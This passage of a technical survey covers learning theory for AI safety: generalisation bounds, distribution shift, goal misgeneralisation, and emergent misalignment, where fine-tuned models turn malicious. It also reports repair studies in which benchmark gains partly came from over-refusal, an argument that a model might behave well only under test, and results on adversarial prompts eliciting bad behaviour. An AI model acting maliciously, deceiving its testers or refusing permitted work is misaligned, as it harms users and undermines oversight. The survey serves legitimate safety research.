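The theorem requires one sample size that works for every target in the class and every distribution, so it doesn't conflict with Soloveichik's learner from the previous section. That learner eventually learns every computable yes/no classification, but the number of examples it will need can't be known beforehand.

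### No free lunch

An infinite VC dimension prevents PAC learning because of the *no-free-lunch theorem*. The theorem applies to any learner that uses $m$ examples drawn uniformly at random from any set of $2m$ inputs. For some yes/no labelling of those inputs, the learned rule has an error rate of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

The proof averages over all possible labellings of the $2m$ inputs. The learner sees at most half the inputs, and on average it gets half of the others wrong. Its average error rate is therefore at least 1/4, so some labelling must give an expected error rate of at least 1/4. If the error rate for that labelling were 1/8 or more with probability below 1/7, its expected value would be less than $\frac17\cdot 1 + \frac67\cdot\frac18 = \frac14$, which is a contradiction. For every $m$, a class of infinite VC dimension contains a rule matching such a labelling,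 so no fixed number of examples is enough.

People also use the name for the claim that, averaged over all possible functions, every learner does equally well on inputs it has not seen. For yes/no functions, every learner gets half of those inputs wrong on average. This follows from the counting argument in the first section, and it seems to imply that no learner is better than any other.

Useful functions are a tiny fraction of those the theorem averages over. There are $2^{1000}$ yes/no functions on 1,000 inputs, and fewer than $2^{100}$ of them have a description shorter than 100 bits. Suppose a learner makes hardly any mistakes on the functions with short descriptions. To keep the overall average at one half, its average error rate on all the others has to rise by less than $2^{-900}$. This learner does far better when the target is a simple rule, and its disadvantage when the target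 is a random table is too small to detect. So although every learner needs some assumption about the target, the averaged theorem doesn't show that every assumption is equally good.

### Bounds for neural networks

These results are of little use for large neural networks. A network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights, so for current models the bounds are *vacuous*, meaning they guarantee no better accuracy than random guessing.

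Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* why measuring the size of the class fails. Networks are often flexible enough to fit training data with random labels. A network trained on images randomly assigned to ten categories can memorise every training label and still mislabel 90% of new images. With real labels, the same architecture may fit its training data just as well and mislabel only 6% of new images. A bound that depends only on the class, the number of examples and the training error has to cover both cases, so it cannot be lower than 90%.

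Bounds based on the size of a network's weights have done no better. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) reports one such upper bound on the error rate, about $4\times10^{21}$%, for a network that misclassifies 5.84% of the test images in CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs.

A more successful method treats rules unequally. Before seeing the data, the developer gives each rule $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. In the union of failure chances, each rule then gets a share $\delta P(h)$ instead of an equal share $\delta/|H|$, and $\ln(1/P(h))$ replaces $\ln|H|$. If a rule's weight is $2^{-C}$, where $C$ is the length in bits of its compressed description, its true error rate exceeds its error rate on $m$ examples by at most

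$$\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The number of other functions the network could have computed no longer matters. With 450,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, a rule that compresses to 5,000 bits has a margin of about 6 percentage points, while one that needs a million bits has a margin of 88 points. The bound also holds regardless of how the learner found the rule.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues used this method to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, treating each document as one example. But there are far fewer documents than weights, so they had to compress the models so heavily that the text they generated was ungrammatical. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) instead counts each token as an example, using a form of the bound that allows tokens to depend on earlier ones.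 This gave non-vacuous bounds for models people used in practice, as large as LLaMA2-70B, with no compression beyond storing each weight in two to four bits. But the new bound only limits what the model's average loss would be if the next token after each training context were drawn again. It gives no guarantee for new contexts.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the token-level bound by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. In the paper's typical example, the guaranteed loss is 1.8 nats per token above a training loss of about 2 nats. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) Roughly, a model that gives the right next token a probability of 13% in training has a guarantee of about 2%, while random guessing over 50,000 tokens gives 0.002%. The guarantee applies to a slightly altered copy of the model, with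 compressed weights and smoothed predictions.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by the number of features active inside it (around ten thousand) instead of the number of weights. Bazinet and colleagues bound the error of an unmodified network by training a second network that has a good error bound. The original network's error rate can't exceed the second network's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree, and measuring their disagreement takes no labels.

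| Model and task | Measured | Guaranteed | Random guessing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR10 images | 5.84% error | 17.36% error | 90% error | Bazinet and colleagues |
| Typical language model, next token | 2.9 bits | 5.5 bits | 15.6 bits | Finzi and colleagues |
| Gemma-2B, next token | 6.43 bits | 13.60 bits | 17.97 bits | *Sparse Semantic Dimension* |
| GPT-2 Small, next token | 7.37 bits | 14.84 bits | 15.62 bits | *Sparse Semantic Dimension* |

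The 17.36% guarantee for images comes from training a second network with the same architecture on a random part of the data and using the rest as an ordinary test set. The guarantee relies more on testing than on any theory of why networks generalise. When Bazinet and colleagues used compression to bound the second network, the guarantee for the original was 35%.

The bounds closest to what a developer wants are for reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tuned a model with four billion weights on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first trained a "teacher" in the usual way, then trained a "student" to imitate it by updating the original model with very few adjustable numbers. They then rounded each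 of those numbers to one of five levels. Only the description of the update counts towards the bound, because the original model is fixed in advance.

The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. With 95% confidence, their guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the original model's and within 6–11% of their measured accuracy. This shows that training improved accuracy beyond the training problems. The guarantee holds only if the problems in use come from the same distribution as the training problems and the original model did not depend on the training problems. The second condition is hard to check when the training problems are public and may have been in the original model's pre-training data. Zhu and colleagues add that no one has shown that much larger models can be compressed this far without losing accuracy.

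Even a tight bound of this kind shows only that a network generalises if it fits its data and compresses well. The main question, why training finds such networks, remains open. Finzi and colleagues trace the compressibility of larger models to regularities in their training curves and in how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, but say that these regularities are unexplained. They also point out that predicting the next token in natural text is not the same as producing good text. This second limitation is more serious for safety, because a low average loss on human writing does not show how often the model's own answers are dangerous.

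### Limits on computation

A learner can have enough examples and still be unable to find a rule that fits them in a feasible amount of time. For example, each key of a cipher with 256-bit keys defines a rule that encrypts the input with that key and outputs the first bit of the result. There are $2^{256}$ rules, so by the formula for finite classes about 18,200 examples are enough for $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$. But trying every key could take $2^{256}$ attempts. There is probably no fast alternative, because a fast learner that predicted these bits much better than chance could tell the cipher's output from random bits, and cryptographers assume that no feasible program can do this for a good cipher.

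If the assumption is correct, some classes can be learned from a modest number of examples but only with an infeasible amount of computing time. A network of moderate size can compute the cipher, so training may fail to find a rule even when the architecture can represent it. There is no particular reason to think that the line between dangerous and harmless requests resembles the output of a cipher. Still, if training fails to find a good rule, collecting more examples may not help.

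A more basic limit is that finite VC dimension no longer guarantees learnability once the learner must be a program, however slow. Sushant Agarwal and colleagues showed this in 2020, when they began the study of this requirement. *On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) adds two conditions: the learner must return a rule from the class, and a program must be able to calculate the sample size. It proves that a class is learnable in this sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite and some program can always find a rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on any given examples.

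Sterkenburg also shows that no program can learn some classes, even if it is allowed to return rules from outside the class. In his example, the inputs are programs, and rule $s$ labels a program yes if it halts within $s$ steps when run on its own code, and no otherwise. Each rule is easy to compute. The VC dimension is 1, since no rule can label the slower of two programs yes and the faster no. But suppose some program could learn this class. Then by the no-free-lunch argument, another program could take any large enough set of inputs and find a labelling of them that no rule in the class produces. We could then write a set of programs that each look up their own label in this labelling, then halt if it is yes and run forever if it is no. Once $s$ is large enough, rule $s$ produces exactly that labelling, which is a contradiction.

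This failure occurs only if the learner must return an answer even when no rule in the class fits the data. If some rule is certain to fit, the learner can find one by enumeration. The failure also does not occur for any finite class of computable rules, such as those a network can express with weights of limited precision. In practice, then, the cipher is a better guide than the halting problem to where training may fail.

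### Deciding whether a class is learnable

*Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) proves that no program can take a description of any class and decide whether it is PAC learnable, or equivalently whether its VC dimension is finite. The proof turns any program $M$ into a class that is PAC learnable exactly when $M$ halts. One way to build such a class is to let its rules take any value at position $n$ if $M$ is still running after $n$ steps, and only 0 otherwise. The VC dimension is then finite if $M$ halts, because only finitely many positions are free, and infinite if $M$ runs forever, because every position is free. Zhao proves a related result and notes that even a program that may change its answer finitely many times before settling cannot decide learnability.

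Some classes are learnable even though a given system of axioms cannot prove that they are. In Caro's example, the rules may take any value at positions that encode two contradictory theorems of the system, and must be 0 everywhere else. If the system is consistent, no such positions exist, so the class contains only the rule that is always 0 and can be learned without any examples. But proving that the class is learnable would amount to proving that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong consistent system cannot prove its own consistency.

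Shai Ben-David and colleagues found an earlier example in 2019, using a different learning problem called "estimating the maximum". They showed that its learnability can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of set theory, and concluded that no quantity like the VC dimension can characterise learnability in general. Their proof allows learners to be arbitrary mathematical functions, including ones no program can compute, and they saw this as the source of the undecidability. Caro's examples use only natural numbers and computable classes, so requiring the learner to be a program doesn't remove undecidability altogether.

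The theorems rule out a procedure that works for every class anyone might describe, but a developer can still analyse a particular class. As Zhao says, once we fix a class we can usually tell whether its VC dimension is finite.

### Which inputs the errors fall on

Suppose a developer has met every assumption and trained a filter on 18.5 million examples, with a guaranteed error rate of at most one in a million. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the filter may still answer one dangerous request in a hundred, because those errors make up only one in a million of all requests. The errors may all fall on one kind of dangerous request, which the filter would then answer every time.

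Fewer examples are enough if they are all dangerous requests. With the same class of $2^{20}$ rules, about 1,850 such examples are enough to limit errors on dangerous requests to 1%, compared with 18.5 million examples of ordinary traffic. But someone first has to collect dangerous requests in the proportions in which users will send them, and also has to use a separate sample to check that the filter doesn't decline too many harmless requests.

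A developer can also weight errors by the harm they do, but the number of examples needed then depends on the worst possible harm. If the worst error does a million times as much harm as an ordinary one, an error rate of $\varepsilon$ limits the average harm only to a million times $\varepsilon$, in units of one ordinary error. Lowering that limit to $\varepsilon$ takes a million times as many examples. If there is no known limit to the harm a single answer can do, no error rate above zero limits the average harm.

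## Does trained behaviour hold in situations the examples left out?

The sample sizes in the previous section apply only when the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training examples. When the two differ, a rule's error rate can rise, and Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound how far. For every rule $h$ in a class $H$,

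$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{use}}(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}(h) + D + \lambda.$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}(h)$ is the error rate on inputs like those in training, which the methods of the previous section can limit. Two rules in $H$ may disagree at different rates on training inputs and on inputs in use, and $D$ is the largest such difference for any pair. $\lambda$ is the smallest total, for any single rule in $H$, of its error rate on training inputs plus its error rate in use.

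To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the rule with the smallest total. In use, $h$ can err only where $h^*$ errs or where the two disagree. They disagree in use at most $D$ more often than in training, and in training they disagree only where one of them errs. Adding these up gives the bound.

In the first section, the rule "hazardous, step-by-step, no licence claimed" was wrong on 1% of requests, until users learned to claim a licence and the kind of request it got wrong grew to 30% of the total. If the other kinds shrink in proportion, $D$ is 29 percentage points for the class of all 256 rules. One of those rules is right on every request, so $\lambda = 0$. The bound is $1\% + 29\% + 0 = 30\%$, which equals the new error rate.

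A developer can estimate $D$ without labels by training a classifier to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs. If no classifier of a suitable kind does better than guessing, $D$ is small. But the estimate needs a lot of data. Even with a million inputs of each type, the formula adds a margin of about ten percentage points for a class of VC dimension 20.

Unlabelled inputs are not enough to estimate $\lambda$, because it includes an error rate in use, which can't be measured without labels. Suppose requests for the maximum dose of a drug make up 20% of the inputs both in training and in use. In training, members of the public send them and the right output is "decline". In use, hospital nurses send the same words and the right output is "answer". The two sets of inputs are identical, so $D = 0$, but every rule gets these requests wrong either in training or in use, and $\lambda$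 is 20%. If the right output had stayed the same, $\lambda$ could be zero and the unlabelled data would be the same, so only labels from use can distinguish the two cases. Ben-David and colleagues also work out how to weight a small labelled sample from use against a large training set.

A more flexible class tends to have a smaller $\lambda$ but a larger $D$. If a network can represent every function, some two of those functions agree on all familiar inputs and disagree on all new ones, so $D$ is at least the share of new inputs. The bound then doesn't rule out the network being wrong on every new input. A trained network's actual behaviour on new inputs depends on its inductive bias, and most of what we know about that comes from experiments.

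### Goal misgeneralisation

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran competently to the end of the level and usually ignored the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its developers rewarded.

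The number of coins collected can overstate how well an agent has learned to seek the coin, because an agent running to the right often hits it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

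Langosco and colleagues found the same failure in other games. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had not shown whether colour or shape mattered. In another game, they rewarded an agent for opening chests, which used up keys. Keys were scarce in training. When they became plentiful, the agent collected all of them before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

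Two parts of the same agent may generalise differently. The CoinRun agent has an "actor", which chooses moves, and a "critic", which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, with or without a coin. But when the researchers let the character pass through that wall, the actor kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

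Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in tests. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere. The maze required more variation. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region. In each case the researchers knew which feature to vary. The original 100,000 levels already differed in many ways, but the coin was always in the same place.

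### Emergent misalignment

Language models can also generalise more widely than their training examples require. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this effect *emergent misalignment*. Similar training on secure code did not produce it.

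Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions in each field and had GPT-4o write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 unrelated prompts, counting an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Models trained on wrong answers in any of the fields became broadly misaligned, but models trained on correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning had the same effect when the grader rewarded wrong answers, even though a reward is only a number and contains no malicious text.

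Such training data fits at least two rules, "give bad advice about cars" and "behave badly". The network can represent the narrow rule. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes models that give bad medical advice and behave normally elsewhere, but training them required an extra penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects. A later paper with nearly the same title, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, reports that the general rule is measurably more stable and more efficient than the narrow one. It also reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict that narrow training would make models behave badly in general.

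Pre-training may explain why the broad rule is easier to learn. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features, to compare models before and after fine-tuning. One feature, labelled a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. If a model already represents a malicious character, a small adjustment can make that character more prominent, whereas to learn a rule limited to one subject, the model must also learn when to apply it.

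Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test prompts before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards, though they describe the overall correlations only as potential signals. The finding suggests that developers could predict some of fine-tuning's effect on alignment from the model they start with.

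The same tendency to generalise can help repair a model. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, warn that some such repairs may depend on superficial features of the data. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed to realign it, and more risky advice did not undo the repair. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the repaired model again.

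The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure it. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. They add that the usual rates depend on the questions, judge and threshold chosen, and that a loss of ability can be mistaken for misalignment.

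### How far repairs generalise

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a larger test of whether good behaviour generalises. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, in models with two to seven billion weights. For each kind of failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. According to Anthropic, where the research took place, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one.

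The improvements carried over to new material. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never optimised for. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then had another model invent new scenarios to provoke each failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The repaired model scored better on average than the original for almost every combination of failure and conversation length.

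Chen and colleagues required each new, unseen benchmark to test the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents had worked on. They treated lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, for example, and did not test whether a repair for one would fix the other. They also did not test whether the repairs would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the repairs barely generalised. Against prompt injection, in which a document or web page contains instructions meant to hijack the model, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on its own benchmark but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others, so the model got worse on one of them. Three teams then worked on jailbreaks, and each made progress on the single benchmark it was given, but their average change on the others was close to zero. Some of the apparent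 progress came from refusing more requests of all kinds. Methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap on one benchmark, compared with 28.6% for those that passed.

Benchmark scores can also overstate how well a repair generalises. The best method against deception closed 82% of the gap on its benchmarks. In the invented conversations, where a judge scored the worst behaviour from 1 (best) to 10, it only lowered the score from 7.5 to 5.7, less than a third of the way to 1. The best method against prompt injection lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1. In both cases, a method from the middle of the agents' own ranking did almost as well as the winner in these conversations, so the later benchmark gains added little.

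### Grue and the reply from inductive bias

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argued in 2024 that no experiments of this kind could show that a language model is aligned. His argument draws on a puzzle that Nelson Goodman published in the 1950s. An object is *grue* if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second implies that any emerald nobody examines before that date is blue.

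Arvan applies this to the functions a model may have learned. Language models are too complex for researchers to deduce these functions from the design, so they must infer them from outputs and internal activity. For every aligned function that fits the observations, infinitely many misaligned ones fit equally well, because each can match the aligned function until some condition arises that nobody has observed yet. For example, a misaligned function could produce good behaviour only during tests. Arvan concludes that researchers can never reliably tell which function a model has learned, and that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment.

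The observation about how many functions fit is correct and resembles the counting argument in the first section, but the conclusion about probability doesn't follow from it. Infinitely many possibilities can't all have the same positive probability, so counting them doesn't show how likely they are. For example, we could give the aligned function a probability of 1/2 and the misaligned ones 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The infinitely many misaligned functions would together be no more probable than the aligned one. The argument would apply equally to emeralds, bridges and medicines, yet few people conclude that the next bridge will probably collapse.

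Training procedures are much more likely to produce some rules than others. Langosco and colleagues repeated their training from different random starting points and got the same behaviour each time. But in those games the agents learned the wrong rule, so a bias towards some rules is not enough unless it favours the one that developers want.

A preference for simplicity does not guarantee that trained behaviour will hold in new situations. Goodman pointed out that simplicity depends on which words we start with. If the basic terms are "grue" (green if examined before a certain date, and otherwise blue) and "bleen" (the reverse), then the definition of "green" has to mention a date. He proposed that we trust predicates with a history of successful use. The features a network forms in pre-training may play a similar role. "Insecure code and nothing else" seems narrower to a person than "malicious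 character", but the second may be easier for the network to express. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines whether generalising from insecure code to malicious character is surprising, given the base model (the network before fine-tuning).

Even with a fixed measure of simplicity, a bias towards short programs mainly makes each particular exception unlikely. If a condition takes 20 bits to describe, the rule "behave well except under this condition" gets about a million times less weight than "behave well". But there are about a million such conditions, so the exceptions together may still have considerable weight. Asking for more labels may not remove them either. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* explains that in the ideal case each question eliminates half the remaining rules, so a million rules need only about 20 questions. But such questions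 can be hard to find, and sometimes none exist. If the candidates are one basic rule and many copies that each differ from it on a single input, each question eliminates only one wrong rule.

Abrahão, Zenil and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Simplicity Bubble Problem in Formal-Theoretic Learning Systems* that every learning algorithm has a dataset size above which some misleading dataset is at least about as probable as any other particular dataset, even if the process that generates the data favours simplicity. Given the misleading dataset, the algorithm settles on a model that looks optimal but fails on new data. However, that size comes from the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function, so the theorem gives little reason to expect this failure with datasets that people can collect.

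The evidence that inductive bias can favour the intended rule comes mainly from cases where the training data varied in the relevant way. A few randomly placed coins were enough to teach an agent to seek coins, and several benchmarks together produced repairs that worked in new scenarios. With less variety, the same kinds of system learned to run right or learned a fix for a single benchmark. None of these experiments tested an exception that applies only under a rare condition absent from both training and testing, so they leave Arvan's worry about such conditions open. They do show that the functions that fit the training data are not all equally likely to be learned.

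### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An adversary who finds inputs that a rule gets wrong can send only those, so the error rate in use may be 100% however low it was in training. Guarantees are still possible if the adversary's options are limited. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro (2019) assume that each input comes from the training distribution, but the adversary may replace it with any variation from a known set. A rule counts as wrong on the original input if it is wrong on any of the allowed variations. They prove that every class of rules with finite VC dimension is learnable by this stricter standard, though the learner may have to return a rule from outside the class.

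An example similar to theirs shows why. Suppose a filter should decline 400 dangerous requests and all of their many possible rewordings. Each rule in the class has 200 weak requests, and there is one rule for every possible set of 200. A rule answers one special rewording of each of its weak requests and declines everything else, and no two rules share a special rewording. The VC dimension is 1, because shattering two inputs would require two rules that answer the same input.

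Now suppose users send only 200 of the requests, and the learner has seen 100 of these. It can choose a rule with no weakness among those 100, but it has no information about which other requests users will send. If the others are a random selection, an adversary can on average get answers to a third of the 200 requests. A majority vote among any three rules in the class would decline every rewording, since at most one of the three answers it, but the vote is not itself a rule in the class.

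Learning a rule that holds across all variations of an input may require a very large training set, because the general bound on the number of examples can grow exponentially with the VC dimension. The learner must also know the set of variations and be able to tell whether a rule fails on any of them. These requirements are reasonable if the adversary can only change each pixel of an image slightly. For language, the set would be every text that makes the same dangerous request, and nobody can list them all.

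*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Yotam Wolf and colleagues, 2023) gives a negative result for language models. It treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved source of text, with a small weight $\alpha$ on the ill-behaved one. As the model reads a prompt, the weights shift toward the source more likely to have written it. Suppose that each sentence typical of the ill-behaved source multiplies that source's odds by about $e^{\beta}$. Then about $\ln(1/\alpha)/\beta$ such sentences bring the odds to even, and further ones make the bad behaviour nearly certain. With $\alpha$ at one in a million and $\beta = 1$, even odds take about 14 sentences and 99% takes about 19. If training makes $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller, both counts rise by only about seven.

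The theorem depends on several assumptions. The ill-behaved source must have some weight, however small, and must stay distinguishable from the other source by a fixed amount as the prompt gets longer. The adversary must be able to use a long enough prompt. The model must also treat a user's text as evidence about how it should continue. A model that learned to behave the same way whatever the user's tone would not satisfy that last assumption, and the theorem does not cover a separate filter on the model's answers. Wolf and colleagues therefore show that making bad behaviour rare is not enough for a model that meets these assumptions, but they do not show that every trained model meets them.

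### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

A learner may be able to avoid errors on unfamiliar inputs by abstaining. The simplest method is to answer only when every rule that fits the training data agrees. If all 256 rules are possible, the filter in the first section abstains on all three unlabelled kinds of request. If the developer assumes that the filter should decline exactly when some combination of features is present, only two rules fit: "hazardous and step-by-step" and "hazardous, step-by-step and no licence claimed". The filter then abstains only when someone who claims a licence asks for hazardous step-by-step instructions.

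A method that abstains whenever the rules that fit the training examples disagree can abstain almost everywhere if the class of possible rules is large. Suppose the target rule declines requests whose danger score lies in one interval, and every training request was harmless. For any new score, some rule that fits the examples declines only requests in a tiny interval around that score, while another declines only requests elsewhere, so the method abstains.

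*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser et al., 2020) avoids this by letting the learner see a batch of unlabelled inputs from deployment before it answers any of them. An adversary may choose any batch. The learner first picks a rule $h$ that fits the training data. It then looks for another rule in the class that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. When it finds no such rule, it uses $h$ on the inputs that are left.

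The wrong answers then make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch. If $h$ still differed from the target on more than that, the target itself would be a rule of the kind the learner was searching for, and the search would have continued. The learner also rarely abstains on inputs like those in training. Each rule it finds agrees with $h$ on every training example, so with enough examples the two can disagree on only a tiny share of such inputs.

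This takes more training data than the usual PAC guarantee. For the class of $2^{20}$ rules in the previous section, 1,850 examples were enough for an error rate of 1% when the distribution stayed the same. By a similar calculation, the learner needs about 320,000 examples to give wrong answers on at most 1% of any batch and abstain on at most 1% of ordinary inputs. It must also search the class for these alternative rules, which may be infeasible for a large network.

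The guarantee does not limit how often the learner abstains when the batch is unfamiliar. If users start asking about a new, harmless subject, the learner may refuse all of their requests. The guarantee also requires that the right outputs have not changed, so it gives no protection in the nurses example, where the requests look completely familiar.

The errors it allows may all fall on the most dangerous requests, as with the PAC guarantee. Also, abstaining is safe only if doing nothing is harmless. A filter can usually decline a request and pass it to a person, but an agent that encounters something unfamiliar halfway through a database migration may do damage by stopping.

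## Which rules about behaviour over time can be learned by trial and error?

The guarantees so far apply to systems that answer one request at a time. An agent that migrates a database takes thousands of steps, and many of the rules it should follow concern the whole sequence. For example, it must never delete a table it hasn't copied, and it must eventually finish. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error.

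The usual model of an unknown environment is a *Markov decision process*. It has finitely many states and actions, and each action in each state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. The learner doesn't know these probabilities. After a finite number of trials, it returns a *policy*, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. The PAC standard here requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy's chance of meeting the requirement is within $\varepsilon$ of the best any policy could achieve. The number of trials may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the number of states and actions, but not on the unknown probabilities.

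### Next, always and eventually

*Linear temporal logic* is a language for stating rules about sequences of steps. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking programs, and reinforcement-learning researchers adopted it because many tasks are easier to state as rules than as rewards. A rule can combine operators such as "next" (written $\mathsf{X}$), "always" ($\mathsf{G}$) and "eventually" ($\mathsf{F}$).

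| Everyday rule | Formula | Can a finite record prove success? | Can a finite record prove failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplug the toaster now and open it at the next step | $a \wedge \mathsf{X}\,b$ | yes | yes |
| The medicine cabinet is always locked | $\mathsf{G}\,a$ | no | yes |
| The tenant eventually returns the keys | $\mathsf{F}\,a$ | yes | no |
| However often the guard has checked the gate, he eventually checks it again | $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,a$ | no | no |

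The three kinds of requirement from the first section can be defined exactly. A rule is a finite-horizon requirement if there is a number $H$ such that any two histories with the same first $H$ steps either both meet the rule or both break it. A rule is a prohibition, like the rule against an unlocked cabinet, if every history that breaks it has done so after some finite number of steps and nothing later can repair the violation. A rule is a liveness requirement, like returning the keys, if every history that meets it has done so after some finite number of steps and nothing later can undo it. Finite-horizon requirements are exactly the rules that are both prohibitions and liveness requirements. The guard's rule is neither a prohibition nor a liveness requirement.

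*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a rule in linear temporal logic is PAC-learnable in an arbitrary unknown environment if and only if the rule is finite-horizon. Of the four rules in the table, only the one about the toaster is finite-horizon.

### Two environments that look the same

The proof uses two environments. In each, the agent starts in a state with two available actions. One action has a small probability $p$ of moving the agent permanently to a good state, and the other has the same probability of moving it permanently to a bad state. Otherwise, the agent stays where it is. The two environments differ only in which action leads to the good state.

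Suppose the rule is "eventually reach the good state", and the learner could be in either of two environments that differ in which action is right. A policy that always takes the right action meets the rule with probability 1, because even an outcome with a tiny chance on each try eventually happens, while one that always takes the wrong action meets it with probability 0. Until the learner has seen a move out of the starting state, the two environments look exactly the same, so it can only guess which action is right.

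The chance that $N$ trials reveal such a move is at most $1-(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is one in a million, 100,000 trials reveal it with a probability of only 9.5%, and it takes about 3 million trials to raise this to 95%. To return a good policy with probability at least $1-\delta$ in both environments, the learner needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

trials. For $\delta = 5\%$ this is about 2.3 million. It is less than 3 million because a learner that has seen nothing still guesses right half the time.

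The learner doesn't know $p$, so it can't tell how many trials are enough. Even 3 million trials give no guarantee, because $p$ might be one in a billion. For any number of trials we fix in advance, some value of $p$ makes the chance of seeing the decisive move as small as we like.

The same two environments rule out learning the prohibition "never enter the bad state". Yang and colleagues extend the result to every other rule without a finite horizon by showing that each has an endless history in which, at every point, later events could still change whether the rule is kept. For example, if the rule is that a cabinet must stay locked, a cabinet that is locked forever meets it, but however long the cabinet has been locked, someone could still unlock it. In the proof, the cabinet stays locked in the starting state and the good state, and is unlocked in the bad state. The agent then keeps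 the rule exactly when it ends up in the good state, so learning the rule is as hard as learning which action leads there. The proof holds even if the learner has a simulator in which it can try any action in any state. Rajeev Alur and colleagues showed independently, at about the same time, that at least one prohibition is not PAC-learnable.

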